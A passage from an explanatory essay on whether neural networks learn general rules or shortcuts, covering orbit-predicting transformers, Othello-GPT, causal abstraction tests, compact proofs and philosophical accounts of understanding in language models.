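In three of the five formulas, the force does not depend on distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on separate heuristics instead of one law. However, the formulas are the best short descriptions that a search program found for the transformer's poor predictions, not the heuristics themselves. They may differ between samples only because no short formula fits well.

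As a control, the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so symbolic regression can find the law when the predictions are good enough. But the control received the masses directly, while the transformer had to infer them. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so that mass is hard to infer from the planet's positions.

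The researchers reduced this problem by including two known force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but it still produced a wrong law, in which the force was proportional to m₁/eʳ.

Three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly at a version of the task. Their training text surely included Newton's law, but the prompt did not say that the numbers to predict were forces. Their failure shows that they did not recognise the law in the data, but they may still have learned it.

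### Objections to the inductive bias probe

The probe tests how a network learns something new, which matters to people who plan to adapt it to other tasks. A poor result could mean either that the network lacks the relevant variable or that it has the variable but fails to use it after a small amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changes the network being tested, a risk described in the subtitle of *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026).

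The paper's own results for Othello give another reason for caution. The researchers labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned copies of a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether the copies treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second, while one with no such training scored 0.71 and 0.84. But the trained transformer was better at predicting which colour had more discs, with 96% accuracy against 75% for the untrained one. Its training had therefore taught it something useful about the board that the test did not detect. Random labels may be a poor way to test for such knowledge, because they have no connection to what is on the board.

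The score was low partly because the copies often treated different boards with the same legal moves alike. Vafa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that networks keep only as much of the state as they need to predict the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi transformer, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar activation patterns. But that transformer also had an accurate map, and the grouping reduced its errors, because the turn it chose was often still legal if it mistook one intersection for another.

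### Training conditions for Kepler and Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the orbit transformer's failure in its training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the input did not show which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the codes that the transformer had learned for these tokens. The best linear readout explained only 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. A network needs accurate distances to apply a law that depends on them. However, these were only the input codes, and later layers presumably represent positions more precisely, since the predictions were so accurate.

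Using fewer intervals helped. In a simpler test with waves, doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much training data for an equally good map. Another solution was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this approach, small errors accumulated from step to step and could send a planet into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely prevented this.

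These changes improved the predictions but did not lead to Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to limit how many earlier positions the transformer could use. In Newton's physics, the last two positions are enough if the time step is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position – previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around the sun, with an acceleration of 1 and a time step of 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle.

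With only two positions available, the transformer's activations contained the force almost exactly. With 100 positions, they contained the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse instead. The table compares the conditions:

| | Vafa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, 100 positions | Liu and colleagues, 2 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 7,000 tokens per axis | Ordinary numbers | Ordinary numbers |
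| Mass of the sun | Varied | Fixed | Fixed |
| Test | Force laws after fine-tuning | Linear probes | Linear probes |
| Force | Wrong laws | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.999 |
| Ellipse | Not tested | R² about 0.998 | R² about 0.9 |

The transformer that could use 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's solution. That solution is not a shortcut on this data, since every orbit in it is an ellipse, but it would fail for three bodies of similar mass, which do not generally move in ellipses.

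Liu and colleagues simplified the original problem. With a fixed sun, the force they probed for depends only on the planet's position, so a network could represent it without learning how gravity depends on mass. They also did not edit the force represented in the activations to test whether the predictions would change to match. They speculate that a network with Newton's solution would predict more accurately on systems unlike those in its training data.

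Researchers can also build in more of the physics. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture. Liu and colleagues supplied much less, but they still used prior knowledge of the answer, choosing two positions because Newton's law needs no more.

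## What separates the shortcut cases from genuine abstraction

The orbit transformers of Liu and colleagues predicted orbits well whether they represented an ellipse or a force. Good scores hid similar differences in the other cases:

| Case | Cue or rule | Revealing test | Internal evidence | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on sentence pairs | "Entailment" if the hypothesis reuses the premise's words | HANS, where shared words often mislead | Nine attention heads serve both the heuristic and the better solution | Clear shortcut |
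| Photographs and X-rays | Source tags, hospital of origin, texture | Edited pictures, X-rays from other hospitals | Heatmaps, which only suggest cues | Clear shortcuts for tags and hospitals; texture disputed |
| BERT on logic puzzles | Number of rules | The same kind of puzzle, sampled differently | None for the trained network | Clear shortcut; other clues unidentified |
| Modular addition | Points on circles at a few frequencies | Every possible sum, with almost no errors | Removing the frequencies damages the answers | General rule; exact method disputed |
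| Small sums in Llama 3 | Ranges, remainders, digit patterns | Ablating the neurons that match a question | Neurons respond to these patterns and raise fitting answers | Heuristics; how organised they are is disputed |
| Addition by waves or pathways | Waves along the number line; rough size plus last digit | Long sums, where carries fail | The same 28 neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours | Partly general; unsettled |
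| Othello | Many rules for a few squares each | Positions where a local rule is wrong | Editing the represented board changes the moves | Board clearly represented; its computation unclear |
| Taxi routes | A map with overlapping codes | Forced detours | Nearly complete map after training on random walks | Good map, unreliable use |
| Planetary orbits | An ellipse, a force or something unidentified | Predicting forces | Depends on how many positions the network can use | No general law in the original network |

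An abstraction should still work when a correlation is broken, work across different formats and tasks, control the answer, and have a short description. Researchers often rely on just one of these criteria, although each can be met by mechanisms that fail another.

### Robustness when a correlation breaks

Researchers settled the clearest cases by testing models on inputs where the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. BERT failed on entailment once shared words no longer indicated it, and on logic puzzles once the number of rules no longer indicated the answer. The modular addition networks passed the strictest possible version of this test, because researchers could check all 12,769 input pairs.

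Nobody can test every pair of ordinary numbers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that no finite set of tests can therefore establish which rule a system follows. They take the argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All of this person's past sums fit addition, but they fit an invented operation called "quus" equally well:

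x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Testing larger numbers doesn't rule out functions like quus, because a sceptic can always move the threshold where they diverge from addition beyond the largest number tested.

Kripke's argument applies to people too, so it gives no special reason to deny that networks follow rules, but it does suggest a reason to look inside them. A network that computed quus would need some component that responds to numbers from 57 upwards, and researchers could search for it. Engineers don't need to answer Kripke's sceptic, who would still ask what makes one description of the mechanism the right one.

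Barman and colleagues also tested whether ten language models could apply a rule after finding it. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The models had to write the general formula, (a – b – c) × d, and then use it on a problem with the same structure but a different story and numbers. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 matching problems, but only 90 when the numbers were much larger.

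In another experiment, the researchers gave the models a digit-by-digit procedure for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% for 5-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit numbers. Independent slips at a constant rate would account for much of this decline, since 90% accuracy over 5 steps would become 0.9⁷, or 48%, over 35. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%, where the same calculation gives 25%, so something else must have gone wrong as the numbers grew.

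Correct answers were also poor evidence that a model had followed the procedure. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps.

### Reuse across formats and tasks

One difference is whether the same mechanism works on more than one kind of input. The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B add months and hours as well as plain numbers, whereas neuron L1N421 in Othello-GPT handles only a single column of the board.

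However, a network may reuse a component across contexts without having learned a general rule. BERT's nine shared attention heads serve both the word-overlap heuristic and the better solution. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" well beyond written sums, but the feature covers only that pair of digits.

A network could also have a general procedure without reusing the same components. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and others searched GPT-2 for a small circuit that could perform a task alone, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Twenty searches produced several circuits with little overlap. Three connections seemed to form a common core, but the model could do without any one of them. In related experiments, backup attention heads took over when researchers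 suppressed a head that copies names.

A network might use separate copies of the same procedure for two formats, so exchanging activations between formats is a better test for a shared procedure than counting shared neurons. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues found that most of the answer-producing components in vision-language models differed between text and images, but they could still swap those components between the two.

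The same difficulty arises when researchers compare different models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways components of two models might correspond: their function, their position, when they develop in training, how they interact with other components, and the geometry of their weights or activations. Trott then examined attention heads that focus on the previous token, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their positions varied much more than their timing. A location such as "layer 1, neuron 421" therefore has little meaning in another Othello network, though the rule that the neuron follows may recur there.

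### Causal mediation

Activation patching shows that an activation affects the answer. To show that the activation works as a particular variable, researchers also have to predict what the new answer will be. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) bases such a test on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate set of neurons, and changing those neurons has the same effect on the output as changing the variable.

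One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first calculates S = x + y, stores S at some location, and then adds z. To test this with an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, S changes from 3 to 9 and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12.

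An answer of 12 would not prove the hypothesis, though. The location might store y + z instead, in which case the network would calculate 1 + 11, which is also 12. A second replacement, from (4, 6, 9), separates the two:

| What the location stores | Answer with (4, 5, 6) | Answer with (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| y + z | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
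| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

The full definition requires the predicted answer for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements that produce the predicted answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this accuracy as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to BERT after fine-tuning it on sentence pairs full of quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". The training set contained only the minimum a simple symbolic program would need to work out all the test answers. BERT scored 88%, and its activations partly matched a tree of logical steps. An older type of network scored 46% and showed no such match. So the same architecture that relied on word overlap after training on MNLI can learn some logical structure when the training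 data requires it.

One way to test for abstraction is to change a variable inside the network and check whether the output changes as predicted. Claude's features for states and Othello-GPT's board representation pass versions of this test, while Dalton's attempts to exchange carries in Olmo-3 mostly failed. But a shortcut can also pass. If a network compares numbers by counting their characters, exchanging the stored count would change the answer exactly as predicted. Causal mediation can identify the variable a network uses, but researchers still have to judge whether it is the right one for the task.

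### Matching any algorithm to any network

A variable need not occupy its own set of neurons, so researchers usually allow a transformation of the activations before they make the exchange. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on this transformation, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

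- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- Some activation in every layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The first three make the result less surprising than it sounds. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated transformation can compute the answer the algorithm would give after an exchange and map it to an activation that produces that answer, so the transformation performs the computation credited to the network.

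The experiments suggest that this danger arises in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a complicated transformation, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random weights. With a linear transformation, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, they came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

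The theorem proves only that a perfect transformation exists. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the transformation from limited data or that the transformation would work on new inputs. The untrained models nevertheless reached their perfect scores on held-out examples. In a smaller task, one of the three algorithms never matched well, probably because the transformation was still not powerful enough.

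Limiting researchers to linear transformations avoids the problem proved in the theorem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not always be true. Some risk also remains, because *Parasite Features* describes false variables that a common search method can construct. Nanda and colleagues' Othello edits are less open to this objection, because adding a fixed vector leaves little room for hidden calculation. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control, like training a probe on random labels.

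### Compression

If a network has learned one rule for many cases, a description of its mechanism should be much shorter than a list of the cases. A store of memorised answers can't be shortened in this way. For example, five frequencies and one formula describe most of what Nanda and colleagues' network does for 12,769 sums.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates.

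One way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. An explanation of the mechanism permits a shorter proof. For example, since the order of the numbers hardly matters to the network, one proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and infers the rest. The shorter proofs guarantee less:

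| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separates the head's two functions and checks each | About 34 million | 95% |
| Also uses the simple pattern in the attention weights | About 2 million | 70% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer calculations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A wrong explanation might permit a short proof, but that proof would give a poor guarantee.

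But a poor guarantee doesn't prove the explanation is wrong. The networks contain small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this assumption can quickly make a guarantee useless, even when the irregularities are small in practice. The problem probably gets much worse in a large language model.

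Compression also does not rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut can be a very short rule. "Pick the number with more characters" is one example, and "answer 'entailment' if the words overlap" is far shorter than any account of English grammar. A short description is evidence against memorised patterns and disorganised heuristics, but showing that the short rule is wrong requires test cases where it no longer correlates with the correct answer.

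### When a list of rules is an algorithm

A network with hundreds of separate rules may still carry out an algorithm, because it has to apply many of them at once. The theory of circuits in computer science helps here. In that field, a circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations that accepts inputs of one size, so adding three-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers require different circuits. A circuit that calculates every carry in a three-digit sum at the same time could use these conditions, where each total leaves out any carry from the right:

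| Carry into | Conditions, any one of which is enough |
|---|---|
| Tens | Units total at least 10 |
| Hundreds | Tens total at least 10; or tens total 9 and units at least 10 |
| Thousands | Hundreds total at least 10; or hundreds total 9 and tens at least 10; or hundreds and tens each total 9 and units at least 10 |

In long addition, a column receives a carry if the digits in some column to its right total at least 10 and those in every column in between total 9. In 286 + 317, the units total 13 and the tens total 9, so the hundreds column receives a carry and the answer is 603. Listing each case separately takes six conditions for three-digit numbers and 210 for 20-digit numbers. Someone who found 210 separate detectors for these conditions in a network might well call them a bag of heuristics, even though one rule generates them all.

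Computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate the circuit for every input size. Without that requirement, the circuits for different sizes could have nothing in common, and each might consist of stored answers. A trained network is usually a single circuit, so the strict definition does not apply to it. Researchers can still ask whether a short rule would generate its components, and how many exceptions the rule would need.

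Othello-GPT is a borderline case. One rule about enclosing discs covers all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. If the network detected every pattern equally well, its detectors would together amount to that rule, applied case by case. But the clearest detectors covered only some of the patterns, and rules like that of L1N421 are sometimes wrong. On present evidence, a description of the network would need a long list of exceptions.

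Nobody has found a rule that predicts which ranges and remainders will have their own neurons in Llama 3. A rule based on waves with a few fixed periods might account for many of these neurons, but not all. A good rule should also predict neurons that researchers have not yet found, which would be a fairer test than fitting it to the known ones.

Training does not directly favor a list with a short generating rule, because it can adjust each of a transformer's neurons separately. Weight decay may favor such a list indirectly, as it seems to have done in networks trained on modular addition.

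Most adults also remember that 6 + 9 is 15, and the school method of addition depends on about 100 such single-digit sums. The method is general because people use the same sums and the same carrying rule in every column, however long the numbers are. Claude's memorised entry for 6 and 9 is therefore not, by itself, evidence against abstraction. It matters much more whether the model can combine such entries in the same way for numbers of any length, and errors in long sums suggest that the models tested so far could do this only imperfectly.

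### Degrees of understanding

If abstraction comes in degrees, then understanding may too. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and each level involves a different kind:

| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
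| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | The circuit for modular addition |

A model can reach the highest level on one task and rely on shortcuts for the next. It can also do both at once, because a language model contains what the two philosophers call a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. They cite research on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit for logical form but was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible, such as "All apples are vegetations". Mechanisms that respond to content had outweighed the logical one.

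People also rely on heuristics, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts, and that this is a large part of why people trust each other's judgement. Finding one good circuit in a language model does not justify the same trust, because that circuit may not determine the model's answer.

In a later paper, Queloz and Beckmann attribute understanding to a model when its internal mechanisms reflect the structure of the subject, the model reliably uses those mechanisms where they apply, and the mechanisms control its output. The taxi transformer trained on random walks meets the first condition well but the other two only partly.

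In a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the model's features for pre-eclampsia, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The model had therefore used the disease as an intermediate step and not just linked words in the question to words in the answer. This supports trust in that type of answer, but the evidence comes from a single case.

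Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that having an internal model of the world is not enough to show understanding. They borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of falling dominoes tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. Using a complete record of every domino, we could explain that it stayed up because its neighbours did. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but the record contains no reference to primes.

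Gupta and Pruthi argue against treating "641 is prime" as another state in the internal model, because a theory of world models that admits any abstract concept as a state would explain little and be hard to refute. They do not deny that AI models could understand things by other means.

Their objection is persuasive against the claim that Othello-GPT understands the game because it represents the board. It is weaker against the modular addition circuit, because that evidence concerns a rule and how the network applies it. Even there, the network may lack something they consider part of understanding a theory, such as knowing which problem the theory solves.

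Other critics reject the word "understanding" for language models and prefer "statistics" or "pattern-matching". Queloz and Beckmann reply that a doctor who consults a model still needs to distinguish pattern-matching that follows the causes of a disease from pattern-matching that follows superficial cues. In their view, drawing that distinction brings back the concept of understanding under another name. They show that the distinction is necessary, but a critic could accept it and still avoid the word.

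### Errors in both directions

Researchers can credit a network with too much abstraction because they find the categories they look for. For example, the Clock formula fit fairly well even for a network that used another method. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) points out that people group the features in attribution graphs by hand, so their concepts shape the result. In the graph for the Dallas sentence, "Texas" labels several related features that the researchers chose to treat as one.

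The same habit can lead researchers to underestimate what a network has learned. Someone who had tried linear probes only for black and white discs in Othello-GPT, and not for "mine" and "yours", might have concluded that the network had no simple record of the board. Behavioural tests of the taxi transformer similarly led to reports that it had no accurate map. Llama's heuristic neurons could be another example if they turn out to be parts of a few waves that the original categories did not include.

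Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are mainly concerned with whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They use the Othello probes to argue that internal methods are too fragile to be used alone. For example, a probe for truth might instead detect what is widely believed, because the two coincide in most training examples. They recommend rigorous tests of behaviour in many contexts, with internal methods as a supplement.

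That advice suits the word-overlap and hospital shortcuts, which behavioural tests exposed without internal evidence. It would not have helped with networks that combine permutations, because every proposed method gives the same answers. In the taxi case, researchers needed both behavioural and internal evidence to discover that the map was good but used unreliably. Standards for such claims are still developing, and Barez and colleagues note recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable findings.

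### Heuristic parts in a larger system

A system can overcome the limits of one of its components. Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers much better when it could run code, and BART solved logic puzzles almost perfectly when an ordinary program applied the rules BART chose.

A much larger example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer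 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude may have used any number of heuristics to find the steps, but Lean would have rejected any step that did not follow.

The certificate shows that the proof is correct, but not how Claude represents prime numbers or whether it adds them by a general method. Gupta and Pruthi quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré on the difference between checking each step of a proof and knowing why the steps come in that order; Lean only checks the steps. No program can check a chest X-ray diagnosis this way, so a hospital depends much more on what the classifier has learned.
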